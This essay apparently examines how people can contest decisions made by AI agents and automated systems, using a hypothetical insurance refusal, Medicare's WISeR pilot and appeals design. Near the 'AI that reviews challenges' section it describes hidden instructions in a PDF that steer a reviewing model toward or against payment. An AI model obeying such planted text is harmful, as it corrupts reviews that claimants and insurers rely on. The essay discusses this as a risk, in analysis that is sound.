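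An injury claim would be harder to automate, because Article 22 doesn't let an organisation rely on a contract alone when a decision uses health data. The UK Information Commissioner's Office warns in *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of its January 2026 report on agents, that an agent may infer or use sensitive data even when its task doesn't call for any. Nadia might mention in an email that she was in hospital when the pipe burst, and the agent might take this into account.

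### Who answers for the result

Regulators agree that an agent can't be held responsible for its decisions. According to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*, the Spanish authority says the law attributes an agent's work to the organisation that deployed it. The ICO similarly says that agents are not legal entities, even if organisations try to blame them for errors. So the insurer is responsible for the refusal Nadia received, even when an outside vendor runs the agent on its behalf.

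This settles less when several firms take part. In one of the AEPD's examples, a clinic's agent automatically sends an insurer data about treatment costs, and each company is responsible for its own use of the data. If the repair firm is also responsible for its own use of the data, Nadia must ask the insurer to review the refusal and ask the repair firm to correct the summary. Either company could do its part while the other did nothing. European authorities frequently disagree about which companies are responsible in their own right and which act for somebody else, according to PPC Land's *EDPB presses EU for data sharing law as AI complaints strain regulators* (2026).

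Reid and colleagues contrast an insurer that controls every agent in its claims process with companies whose agents meet in a shared marketplace or on the open internet. The insurer can trace and fix a mistake anywhere in the process. In the other settings, a failure can arise between agents, outside any single company's controls. The Dutch government has told parliament that it may become unclear who is responsible for what an AI assistant does (Tweede Kamer, 2026). The government was answering questions about personal assistants such as OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can access a user's whole computer. The Dutch regulator's warning about OpenClaw, reported in PPC Land's *Dutch authority flags open source AI agents as a Trojan horse* (2026), was about hacking and data leaks, not decisions about people.

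### Harms that nobody notices and actions that nobody can undo

Nadia at least knows that the insurer refused her claim. If the agent had paid her €4,500 instead of €6,000, she might have thought this was what the policy allowed. She also wouldn't know if it had put her claim in a slower queue or never looked for a document that would have helped her. An agent that manages a marketplace could likewise show a seller's products to fewer buyers for months before closing the account, and the seller would get a message only about the closure.

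The ICO calls uses of data that people don't know about, and so can't object to, "invisible processing". In a separate example about the right to have wrong data corrected, it describes a letting agency whose system judges a prospective tenant on incorrect information. Today such a system might use only sources the agency has approved. A future agent could search many more by itself and draw further conclusions from what it found, which would make the original error hard to find and correct. An error in an agent's memory could also affect later decisions, including decisions about other people.

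A successful appeal cannot undo every action an agent takes. The AEPD lists permanently deleting data, sending messages and making payments as irreversible, and suggests requiring human approval before an agent takes such a step. Suppose the insurer's agent reports Nadia to an industry fraud register and deletes her photographs when it closes the file. The insurer can still pay her €6,000 later, but other insurers may already have copied the report, and she may have lost her best evidence. A right to contest comes too late for these actions, so the check needs to happen before the agent acts. An employee could approve only the fraud reports and deletions, and let the agent collect documents on its own.

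### What a reviewer would need to see

A reviewer needs the data and the formula to check a score, but has to reconstruct what the agent did to check Nadia's refusal. Most of the records in this table appear in the Spanish guidance.

| Record | What a reviewer could find out |
|---|---|
| Documents and data as the agent received them | Whether a fact was wrong or missing |
| Each search, each tool the agent used and each reply | Whether the agent looked in the right place |
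| Messages from other companies' agents | Which company introduced the mistake |
| Model version, instructions and settings | Whether the same system is still available to test |
| Contents of the agent's memory at the time | Whether an earlier case influenced this one |
| Actions and human approvals, with times | What somebody has to undo, and who could have prevented it |

The agent's own account of its reasons can't replace these records, since a model's stated reasons may leave out what influenced it. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that American agencies also keep a dossier on each AI system, documenting its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. A dossier would help a court judge the system as a whole, but it wouldn't show that the word "damp" in Nadia's file referred to the bathroom.

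The AEPD warns that detailed logs can turn into surveillance, and it recommends that components shared between several processes, such as a language model, store as little content as possible. The insurer would then have to keep the full record itself, separately for each process. Keeping that record is harder with agents that exist for only a few minutes. The ICO says oversight is complicated by agents that a company's staff start for one task and then discard. If the record disappears with the agent, there is nothing left to review.

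Rerunning an agent on the same claim doesn't necessarily reproduce its decision. According to the Spanish guidance, a small variation, such as a delayed reply from an outside service, can lead the agent to take different steps. The guidance attributes this to poor control rather than to an unavoidable property of agents. It recommends recording the inputs, the intermediate data and the settings that govern randomness, so that somebody can rerun the agent with them.

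Even that may not be enough to reproduce a decision if the model runs on somebody else's servers. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab gave a language model the same request 1,000 times with its randomness setting at zero and got 80 different answers. The server processed requests in groups, and the group's size slightly changed how the computer rounded its calculations. After they rewrote the software, all 1,000 answers were identical. Exact repetition is therefore possible, but an insurer would have to require it from its supplier in advance.

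Rerunning an agent can help a challenger even if the original run can't be reproduced exactly. If the insurer ran its agent 100 times on Nadia's original documents and it refused the claim 60 times and paid it 40 times, she would have a strong argument that the refusal had depended partly on chance. If it refused the claim all 100 times, she would know only that the agent was consistent, and it could still be wrong. The test also has to happen soon after the decision. The Uber drivers waited about six years for the Dutch regulator's decision, and after that long the insurer's supplier may have withdrawn the model.

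### What organisations have deployed

Some insurers already use agents much like the invented one. The German insurer Allianz introduced Project Nemo in Australia in July 2025. According to the company, seven agents process claims of up to A$500 for food that spoiled in power cuts. They take less than five minutes to check such things as the policy, the weather and signs of fraud, and an employee makes the final decision on payment. The low limit keeps any mistake small, but an employee who receives a finished recommendation on an A$300 claim has little reason to examine it closely.

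Much more evidence is available about a pilot in traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself. Under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), private technology companies review requests for advance approval of more than a dozen procedures in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. They started accepting requests on 5 January 2026, for treatment from 15 January, according to the *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* reports that two of the planned services start later and account for less than 1% of Medicare's spending on the services in the pilot.

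*AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) explains that the agency invited the companies to use AI, but that a human clinician must review every denial. WISeR therefore tests AI-supported review and can't show what would happen if AI agents denied treatment on their own.

In Texas, about 62% of requests were approved at first, and the rate rose to 84% after physicians reviewed the rest, according to Washington Post figures in Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. Of the 38 in every 100 requests that initially failed, 22 (58%) were then approved, so the human review clearly wasn't a formality. But the figures cover a short period in one state, and they don't show whether the first review was wrong or doctors had since supplied missing documents.

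The right to appeal begins only after treatment. A doctor can ask for approval in advance or treat the patient first and submit a claim. According to congress.wiki's *Record* (2026), a page from the US Senate's proceedings, if the company doesn't approve a request, Medicare denies the later claim for payment, and the doctor or patient can appeal that denial. A patient whose doctor won't risk an unpaid operation may therefore never have a claim to appeal. The doctor can resubmit the request as often as necessary, but the same company reviews it each time.

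The companies earn a share of the savings when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim. To balance this, they must cover the cost of resubmissions and lose their payment for any refusal overturned on appeal, according to CMS's *WISeR Payment Methodology*. The penalty for losing appeals is weak if few people appeal. In 2022, appeals reversed 1.8% of traditional Medicare's refusals of advance approval, and at that rate a company would keep its payment for about 98 of every 100 refusals. The cost of resubmissions is probably the stronger incentive to get the first review right.

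Early reports from WISeR are mostly bad. Doctors and patients told Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, about errors and red tape, while federal officials said that advance approval can reduce fraud and costs. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued for the programme's records. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, says the first 1,000 or so pages show widespread delays and denials, and reports of harm to patients. Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, use a second batch to argue for stricter legal limits on automated decisions by government. The EFF campaigns on this issue, but the second batch includes the agency's own letters. Hanson reports that between January and March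 the agency confronted four of the six companies over backlogs, missing paperwork or questionable patterns of denials.

The agency found these problems within weeks of the launch by watching the companies, much sooner than appeals could have revealed them. Outsiders still lacked the basic figures that summer. In a June letter published by the Office of Representative DelBene (2026), members of Congress asked for the appeal rate and the number of requests approved, refused and dismissed in each state.

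Canada has taken a more cautious approach with visas. In January 2022 its immigration department said that software had helped officers assess more than half a million visitor visa applications since 2018. The software is a predictive model, not an agent. It sorts applications and can find routine applicants eligible, but it can't refuse anyone, so there are no automated refusals to contest. Applicants whom the software doesn't classify as routine may still wait longer without knowing why.

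Online platforms and companies such as Uber have suspended accounts automatically for years, mostly with fixed rules and models that classify behaviour. Agents could also question the user and collect evidence. American federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact", according to Caputo. That total covers AI of every kind, so it doesn't show how many agents decide about people. In January 2026 the ICO considered many uses of agents unproven or still in development. It plans to use a code of practice on AI and automated decisions to explain what it expects from organisations that use agents.

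### AI that writes challenges

AI tools can help with several of the steps at which people give up. Fight Health Insurance, a free tool that the software engineer Holden Karau launched in 2024, drafts appeals against American insurers' refusals. A general chatbot can similarly help a tenant or a bank customer by explaining a refusal letter, finding the relevant rule and turning an angry message into an argument that a reviewer can check. Such tools could help the people in the Dutch survey who hadn't complained because they didn't know where or how.

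The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) received 2,725 complaints in 2025, up from 555 in 2024, and linked the rise to AI tools, according to Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints* (2026). The article gives the increase as almost 500%, but it is about 390%. Only 133 of the complaints were admissible.

Many of the complaints were about companies or national authorities, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises only the EU's own institutions. Some of the complainants may have had a good case and sent it to the wrong office. A better tool would have directed them to the right one. The EDPS still has to sort the complaints, and if each of the 2,592 inadmissible ones takes 15 minutes, that is 648 hours of work.

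In Ireland, contacts with the data protection authority rose by 45% in 2025, and in early 2026 they were 60% above the 2024 level. The Law Society of Ireland's *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints* reports that the authority attributes the trend largely to people drafting complaints with language models. Coin-Deleau's *EU privacy watchdogs tackle surge in AI-driven GDPR complaints* (2026) reports a similar trend across Europe, with 2025 a record year for many authorities. EU authorities were already receiving over 100,000 complaints a year by 2024. Something similar may be happening at patent offices. Naito notes that applications in Japan reached 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the November number, and that trade publications suspected AI-assisted drafting.

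The European Data Protection Board said in its July 2026 warning that complaints were becoming more numerous and more complex, partly because of "the increased use of AI". That phrase could cover complaints about AI systems as well as complaints written with AI. Authorities usually can't tell how somebody wrote a complaint, and more automated decisions would produce more complaints even if nobody used AI to write them. The timing makes AI drafting a plausible cause of much of the rise, but nobody seems to have measured its share.

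Whether the extra complaints improve oversight depends on who files them. Reviewers will correct more errors per hour if AI mainly helps people who received wrong decisions, but the share of good cases will fall if AI makes every refusal equally easy to challenge. The number of admissible complaints at the EDPS in 2024 would be a useful comparison, because an increase from, say, 60 to 133 would mean that the tools had helped some people as well as increasing the total number of complaints.

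### AI that reviews challenges

Organisations can respond by using AI themselves. Caputo argues that AI could make government decisions easier to understand, because it can translate technical material, identify the assumptions behind a conclusion and let courts and the public question a large record with little effort. In Nadia's appeal, a model could compare the repair firm's summary with the inspector's notes in seconds and flag that the damp was in another room, whereas a tired employee with 40 files might not open the notes.

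The American Arbitration Association, a large private organisation that resolves disputes, introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction cases argued only in writing. The system analyses the claims and evidence and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews and signs. Both parties have to agree to use it. That makes it a poor model for appeals against an insurer's automated refusals, since the claimant has no comparable bargaining power and may have to accept whatever procedure the insurer offers.

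A plan in Nevada involves something closer to the kind of appeal that Michigan's claimants needed. In September 2024 Gizmodo reported that the state's unemployment agency had hired Google to build a system that would read transcripts of appeal hearings and recommend a ruling to a human referee. The agency hoped to cut the work from several hours to a few minutes. But the referee would have used that time to think about the case, and may defer to a finished draft, as people often do with a machine's advice.

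Some reviewers use AI without any official plan. Naito cites an estimate that AI wrote 21% of the reviews for a leading machine learning conference in 2026. If academic reviewers do this, overworked appeal staff probably will too. Their organisation might then not know that it was no longer providing the human review it had promised.

Fully automating appeals would conflict with several laws. Where the safeguards in Article 22 of the GDPR apply, a person can demand human intervention, and the Digital Services Act bars platforms from deciding complaints by software alone. AI can still prepare the file for the person who decides, but this creates a new opportunity for manipulation. The AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, warns that a PDF can contain instructions that people cannot see but an AI agent follows. A dishonest claimant could hide a sentence telling the reviewing model to recommend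 payment, and a repair firm with a stake in the outcome could hide one telling it to recommend against payment.

### When the reviewer makes the same mistake

A second opinion is most useful if the second reviewer makes different mistakes. Suppose an insurer's model wrongly refuses 1,000 claims, and all the claimants appeal to a second model that is wrong 5% of the time. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first model's, it will confirm about 50 of the wrong refusals. If it repeats half of the first model's mistakes, it will confirm 500, even though its overall error rate may still be 5%.

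Language models make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when different companies had built them. Buying the reviewing model from another supplier may therefore help less than expected.

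Shashwat Goel and colleagues found a related problem in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also from 2025. Models grading other models' answers favoured models similar to themselves, and models' errors became more alike as the models improved. Newer models have since replaced those in both studies, so the exact figures are out of date.

These studies also don't quite measure how often a second model is wrong when the first one was, which is what matters in an appeal. How often two wrong models agree is no substitute, because on a yes-or-no refusal they always do. An insurer could measure the error rate by collecting refusals it knows were mistakes and counting how many the second model confirms. No such figure appears to be public for WISeR or the AI arbitrator.

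Naito has a more general objection to AI checking AI. A checker that is sometimes wrong needs checking too, and a person who signs off on its result without checking it certifies something that nobody has really reviewed. This is a fair criticism of an untested reviewer, but it also applies to human reviewers, and the radiologists and judges in the experiments were often wrong. An AI reviewer is at least easier to test, because an organisation can run it on thousands of old cases overnight without affecting anybody.

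Similar models are only one source of shared errors. People and software tend to reach the same wrong conclusion when they review the same faulty file. A model from a different company, given only the summary "long-term damp present", would probably refuse Nadia's claim again. Even the insurer's original model might approve it if given the inspector's notes.

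## Ways to make contestation work at high volume

Showing the inspector's notes to Nadia's reviewer would fix one insurance claim, but an insurer that refuses thousands of claims needs a procedure that always gives reviewers these notes. Lawyers have disagreed for about 50 years over whether such procedures should rely on challenges by individuals or on the organisation's own checks.

### Individual rights or better management

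In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their benefits. Four years later, the law professor Jerry Mashaw argued that hearings and appeals could not make mass benefit decisions fair. In *The New Due Process*, Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer (2026) recount his reasoning that an appeal suits an assertive person who knows the programme's rules and is "skillful in developing and presenting facts", and that few claimants fitted that description. Mashaw wanted agencies to find errors themselves by checking samples of their decisions. They would also set standards for accuracy and speed, and retrain staff who kept making the same mistakes.

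Simon makes a related criticism in *The Rule of Law and the Two Realms of Welfare Administration*. *Goldberg* treats fairness as something individuals claim for themselves, in a process separate from the offices that make the ordinary decisions. A claimant can win without those offices changing anything.

*Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) extended the problem to software. Hearing officers tend to presume that the computer is right, and notices give people too little information to prove otherwise. The *Mathews* test also works badly, because finding a fault in a system is a large one-time expense while the benefit builds up over many cases. Nobody will pay an expert €50,000 to find a fault over one €500 benefit, but the same fee is only €50 per decision if it corrects 1,000 decisions. Colorado's benefits system issued hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions after it started in 2004.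 *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2020) adds that early systems kept no audit trail from which a challenger could learn the reason for a decision. Citron's remedy is in part "inquisitorial", with officials looking for errors themselves.

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, make the fullest case for an individual right to contest AI decisions. American proposals had concentrated on impact assessments and audits and had mostly ignored the affected person. Kaminski and Urban want a right to contest alongside those tools, as in the GDPR, and they look for lessons in the schemes private companies already use to handle large numbers of disputes, such as those over credit card charges.

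Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale were more sceptical in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017). They argued that rights to an explanation burden individuals, who mostly lack the time, money and expertise to use them, and they put more hope in duties that organisations must fulfil in advance. The Dutch survey supports them, since many people who hadn't complained didn't know that they could, or how. But this is an argument against relying on individuals alone, which Kaminski and Urban don't propose.

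In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision. Machines can make fewer errors than people at tasks that suit machines, and individuals may be "too erratic and uncertain a safeguard" compared with frequent audits. Huq instead suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" from a system that avoids flawed training data and meets common industry standards.

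Huq also describes the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman refused housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. Nobody caught the mistake until one conscientious person looked into the result. A system that met Huq's standards could still occasionally flag the wrong person, who would need a way to contest the result. Huq's right would also be enforceable in court, so somebody would still have to sue.

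Marcus and colleagues write that most American civil cases now set a bank, landlord or agency with a lawyer against a person without one. These people already have the right to a hearing and an appeal but can't use it effectively, so Marcus and colleagues largely accept Mashaw's diagnosis. They object that management alone leaves the person out. A standard form brings out the relevant facts but limits how people can tell their story, and a quality check on a file gives nobody a hearing. Relying on helpful judges isn't enough either, because judges with crowded schedules lack the time. Marcus and colleagues would keep the hearing, require judges to ask questions, and make courts monitor their own errors.

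Combining individual challenges with audits is the most convincing position, because people and audits supply different information. Nadia may know that the damp was in another room, while only the insurer can count how many claims it refused because a report was badly summarised. The practical question is how much of the work to move from her to the insurer.

### Notices that identify the decisive fact

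Marcus and colleagues use *Turner v. Rogers* (2011) as a model. In that case, a father had gone to jail for twelve months over unpaid child support. The judge had asked whether he wanted to say anything, but nobody had told him that the outcome depended on whether he could pay. The Supreme Court did not require the state to give him a lawyer, but it did require safeguards, such as telling him that his ability to pay was critical and giving him a form to report his finances.

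An automatic notice could do the same for a refused claim. In Nadia's notice, the insurer could say it had recorded long-term damp, include the report and ask her to reply if that was wrong. She would learn of the decision, the software's role and the reason in one message.

Notices alone don't produce many challenges. Medicare Advantage patients are told about refusals but leave nearly nine in ten unchallenged. Courts have mostly confined *Turner* to child support cases. Caputo expects AI to make individual explanations much cheaper to produce, including advice on what evidence an appeal would need, but the agency would have to make sure the explanations gave the actual reasons for its decisions.

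Detailed reasons for a decision can help fraudsters. To limit this risk, a platform could tell a driver which trips it questions but not what score triggers a suspension, since an honest driver can explain a trip without knowing that score.

### Suspending the decision until review

*Goldberg* is the best-known test of suspending a decision while it is contested. At the time, New York's rules required a hearing within ten working days of a request and a decision within twelve more. The judgment, as reproduced in the online collection Open Casebook, records a concession that officials did not keep to these limits. Recipients whose benefits had already stopped had to go without them during the delay.

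Suspending a decision until the review is finished makes the agency pay for the delay, instead of the person challenging it. Suppose an agency decides to stop benefits of €800 a month for 10,000 people, and 2,000 of them challenge the decision. Each month of review then costs the agency €1.6 million in continued payments. If half the challengers lose, €800,000 of that goes to people who weren't entitled to it. The agency therefore has a strong reason to finish the reviews in one month rather than six.

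But even a hopeless challenge now gets someone €800 a month, so more people will file one. Henry Friendly, a federal judge, warned in 1975 that thousands of court-like hearings a month would cause delay and confusion. Some American benefit programmes let the state recover the payments from people who lose. This discourages weak challenges, but it also scares off people with good ones who can't risk a debt.

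*Adaptable Due Process* (Parkin, 2012) describes a court ruling that allowed creditors in New York to freeze bank accounts without a prior hearing, because a warning would let debtors hide their money. Bernie Huggins had his account frozen in October 2000, although it held only disability benefits, which the law exempts from seizure. Since 2011 a federal rule has required banks to check for recent federal benefit payments and leave up to two months' worth available. This automatic protection is better than a right to challenge the freeze, because the account holder doesn't have to do anything and a dishonest debtor gets no warning.

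### Making the organisation prove its case

Robodebt made people disprove their debts. American law on credit reports roughly reverses this burden. If a consumer disputes an entry, the credit bureau must investigate, usually within 30 days, and delete the entry if it can't verify it. In a study that the Federal Trade Commission reported to Congress in 2012, about one in five participants had an error that a bureau corrected after a dispute. But some "credit repair" firms exploit the rule by disputing accurate entries in the hope that the lender won't answer in time.

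A credit card holder who disputes a charge in time does not have to pay it while the card company investigates, and the company must then correct the bill or explain why it is right. This process is fairly easy to run because the sums are usually modest and merchants keep records.

Freiesleben and colleagues note that organisations often have little incentive to hand over evidence that people could use against them. Organisations would have more reason to do so if they lost any challenge in which they failed to produce the evidence. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) proposes short, published deadlines and says that an organisation's silence should not count as a refusal. A legislature could go further and let the challenge succeed if the organisation misses the deadline.

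The organisation should bear the burden of proof when it wants to withdraw something it has already granted. This rule suits first applications less well, since the applicant usually holds the evidence. A small landlord or employer might also lose good cases because of poor records, so small organisations may need longer deadlines and simpler record-keeping duties.

### Reviewers from outside

Abiri is concerned with whether people accept AI systems' authority, which accuracy alone doesn't guarantee. An appeal helps build that acceptance only if the reviewer is impartial, can see the records and does not depend on the company to choose the cases. Abiri cites Meta's Oversight Board, which has made Meta more transparent but whose dependence on the company limits its access to data and its influence on what happens next.

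Acceptance is a poor measure of whether reviewers correct mistakes, though. Abiri also cites a Chinese study in which a policy's legal form made people more likely to see it as legitimate, even when the policy was online censorship. An appeals body could reassure people while reversing very few decisions.

Independent review is of limited use if the reviewer sees only the evidence from the original decision. American veterans who are refused benefits can choose a "Higher-Level Review", which doesn't allow new evidence. Hennings, a former judge at the Board of Veterans' Appeals, reports in *Seven Years of the Appeals Modernization Act* that this route has the lowest success rate of any, and considers the result predictable. Appeals with a hearing appear to succeed more often, but Hennings thinks this is because of which cases go to a hearing.

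Reviewers should therefore look for new evidence as well as accept it. Jacobus tenBroek, a scholar of welfare law, argued in 1956 that hearing officers should identify the issue and help claimants sort out their evidence. Nadia's reviewer should request the inspector's notes even if she doesn't know they exist. This takes longer than reading a summary, and small companies could hardly afford it alone, so they would need a shared body like the ones that hear disputes about online platforms.

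### Challenging decisions together

Article 80 of the GDPR lets a person authorise a non-profit organisation to complain to a regulator or go to court for them. Member states may also let such organisations act without anyone's authorisation, except to claim compensation. Representation helps people who can't manage a complaint themselves and lets the organisation compare cases. The complaint that led to the Uber fine did both, but it took about six years.

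The EU's Representative Actions Directive of 2020 lets approved organisations sue companies that break certain consumer laws, including the GDPR. A court can order a company to stop a practice without proof that any particular consumer lost money. The directive protects consumers against businesses, so it doesn't help someone whose benefit a public agency has stopped. It also lets each country decide whether its residents must join a compensation claim or are included unless they opt out. Robodebt's second settlement, which required registration, suggests that many people will miss out if they have to join.

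The remedies don't fit automated decisions very well either. The directive's list includes compensation, repair and reimbursement but doesn't mention reconsidering a refused application. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes several versions of a group right to contest AI systems. Such a right would have suited the applicants to the British medical school, whose rejections looked like discrimination only when someone looked at them together.

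In the United States, the court that hears veterans' appeals accepted in August 2018 that it could hear class actions about system-wide problems. Veterans' groups soon filed cases about problems including long delays and unlawful rating decisions, according to the American Constitution Society (2018). Class actions can also serve the people who run them. A litigation funder may prefer a quick settlement to a change in the software, so a judge should check what the affected people will get.

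### Rerunning all like cases

A duty to rerun similar cases would cover everyone affected by the same defect, including people who never knew about it, whereas a class action covers only members of the class. Caputo points out that reversing one official's decision does little for the rest of an agency, but a court-ordered improvement to a shared algorithm affects every case the algorithm handles. That improvement helps only future cases, however, unless the agency also revisits old ones.

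British financial regulation has a mild version of this duty. A firm that discovers a recurring problem through complaints should consider compensating customers who haven't complained. The results have been mixed. After banks mis-sold payment protection insurance on a huge scale, the regulator still ran a two-year advertising campaign urging people to decide whether to complain before an August 2019 deadline.

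A bill before the US Congress would have let the Board of Veterans' Appeals group appeals that raise similar questions, according to testimony by the Congressional Research Service (2024). Grouping appeals would save work, but the bill covered only appeals already before the board, so it wouldn't have directly helped veterans who hadn't appealed.

Grouping cases can also hurt people. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) describes an arbitration scheme in which three test cases governed all the remaining claims, although the other claimants had no notice of those cases and no part in them. A court found the scheme unconscionable under California law, partly for this reason. Under a fair duty to rerun, a successful challenge would therefore reopen the other cases, but an unsuccessful one would bind only the person who brought it.

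The organisation also has to decide which cases are alike. If a clerk mistyped Marta's income, the error affects only Marta's case. If an import program swapped digits for everyone whose data came from one payroll company, the organisation can find the other cases by searching for that company's records. Retraining a model makes this harder because the new model may refuse people the old one approved, as well as approve people it refused. Suppose a lender's new model would approve 300 of 1,000 past refusals but refuse 200 people who already have loans. The lender should make offers to the 300 and leave the 200 existing loans in place, since those borrowers have relied on its approval.

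Caputo proposes that an agency give public notice whenever an update materially changes a system's outcomes, its reasoning or its effect on different groups. The agency could also rerun recent refusals whenever it gives this notice. Rerunning some decisions wouldn't help, though. If a job has gone to someone else, the employer can offer only compensation or an interview for the next vacancy.

### Publishing outcomes and auditing decisions

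Abiri wants a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any rule changes that followed. Challengers could then cite earlier wins, which Robodebt's victims couldn't do because the tribunal rulings were unpublished. The register would have to leave out personal details, and a company with three appeals a year might be unable to publish them without identifying someone. Its usefulness would also depend on what it records. Hennings complains that the published figures on veterans' appeals don't show whether having a representative changes the outcome, which is needed to judge whether the system is fair.

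The best evidence on audits comes from the same veterans' board. Under a programme that started in 1998, staff attorneys checked a random sample of judges' draft decisions before they became final, 5–10% of the total according to *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* by Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues. If the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote a memo so that the judge could correct the draft. Random selection made the programme a natural experiment. If the reviews worked, the checked decisions should have led to fewer appeals and fewer cases sent back by the courts than the unchecked ones.

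Both rates were "indistinguishable" with and without review, according to Stanford Law School's *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System*. In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues examined more than 500,000 cases and concluded that the board used the programme to give Congress the appearance of accuracy. The board decided 85,000 cases a year and advertised an accuracy rate of 94%. Ames, who had run its quality review office, called that rate "essentially arbitrary" (Medical Xpress, 2019).

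The experiment could not detect whether the memos taught judges to write better decisions in general, because the unchecked cases would have improved too. It does show that the reviews failed to improve the decisions they covered. At 5% of 85,000 decisions, that would be about 4,250 wasted reviews a year.

The board has since had both signals that an audit system needs, because it checks a random sample each month and monitors what happens to its decisions in court. But the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that the board hadn't fully assessed the causes of its common errors. The Social Security Administration goes further by using its random samples to guide training. Ames and colleagues recommend combining internal management with outside intervention and oversight by the people affected.

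Caputo proposes "deference to audit", under which courts would presume that the technical side of an agency's AI decisions was reasonable if the agency had audited the system to a set standard. Challengers could still win by identifying a specific flaw. The findings about the veterans' board show a risk in this proposal, because a court that trusted the board's own 94% figure would have deferred to a nearly meaningless number. Caputo does ask for independent verification, but the auditor should also have to compare its results with successful appeals and investigate any large gap.

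### Which design suits which decision

| Decision | Stakes, reversibility and volume | Most suitable designs |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a benefit or closing a worker's account | High stakes, lasting harm within weeks, high volume | Suspension except in urgent cases, burden on the organisation, rerun of like cases |
| Demanding money back | Medium to high stakes, reversible if collection waits, high volume | No collection during review, burden on the organisation, rerun |
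| Refusing a loan or an insurance claim | High stakes, partly reversible, high volume | Notice of the decisive fact, outside reviewer who accepts new evidence, rerun |
| Rejecting a job applicant | High stakes, hard to reverse, high volume | Audits before and during use, collective action |
| Removing a post | Usually low stakes, easily reversible, very high volume | Complaint within the app, rerun after a rule error, published outcomes, audits |
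| Reporting someone to a fraud register | High stakes, very hard to reverse, lower volume | Human approval beforehand, notice, burden on the organisation |

Volume matters mainly for reruns and audits. A landlord who uses software to screen 20 applicants a year has too few cases for a random sample to be informative. The company that sells the same software to 5,000 landlords handles 100,000 applications a year, so it should run the audits and tell every landlord when one applicant's challenge reveals a defect. The landlord would still have to send the notice and reconsider the application.

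When a decision has low stakes and is easily reversed, reviewing it individually can take more effort than the mistake justifies. If a platform wrongly hides a post for a day, a 30-minute review may come too late to matter, and correcting the rule that hid it will help far more people. Suspending a decision until it has been reviewed is worth the expense when waiting a few weeks for the review could lead to someone losing their home. An agency could start by suspending decisions in those cases and measure how long reviews take, how many challengers win and how much money it fails to recover from those who lose, before extending suspension to smaller claims.
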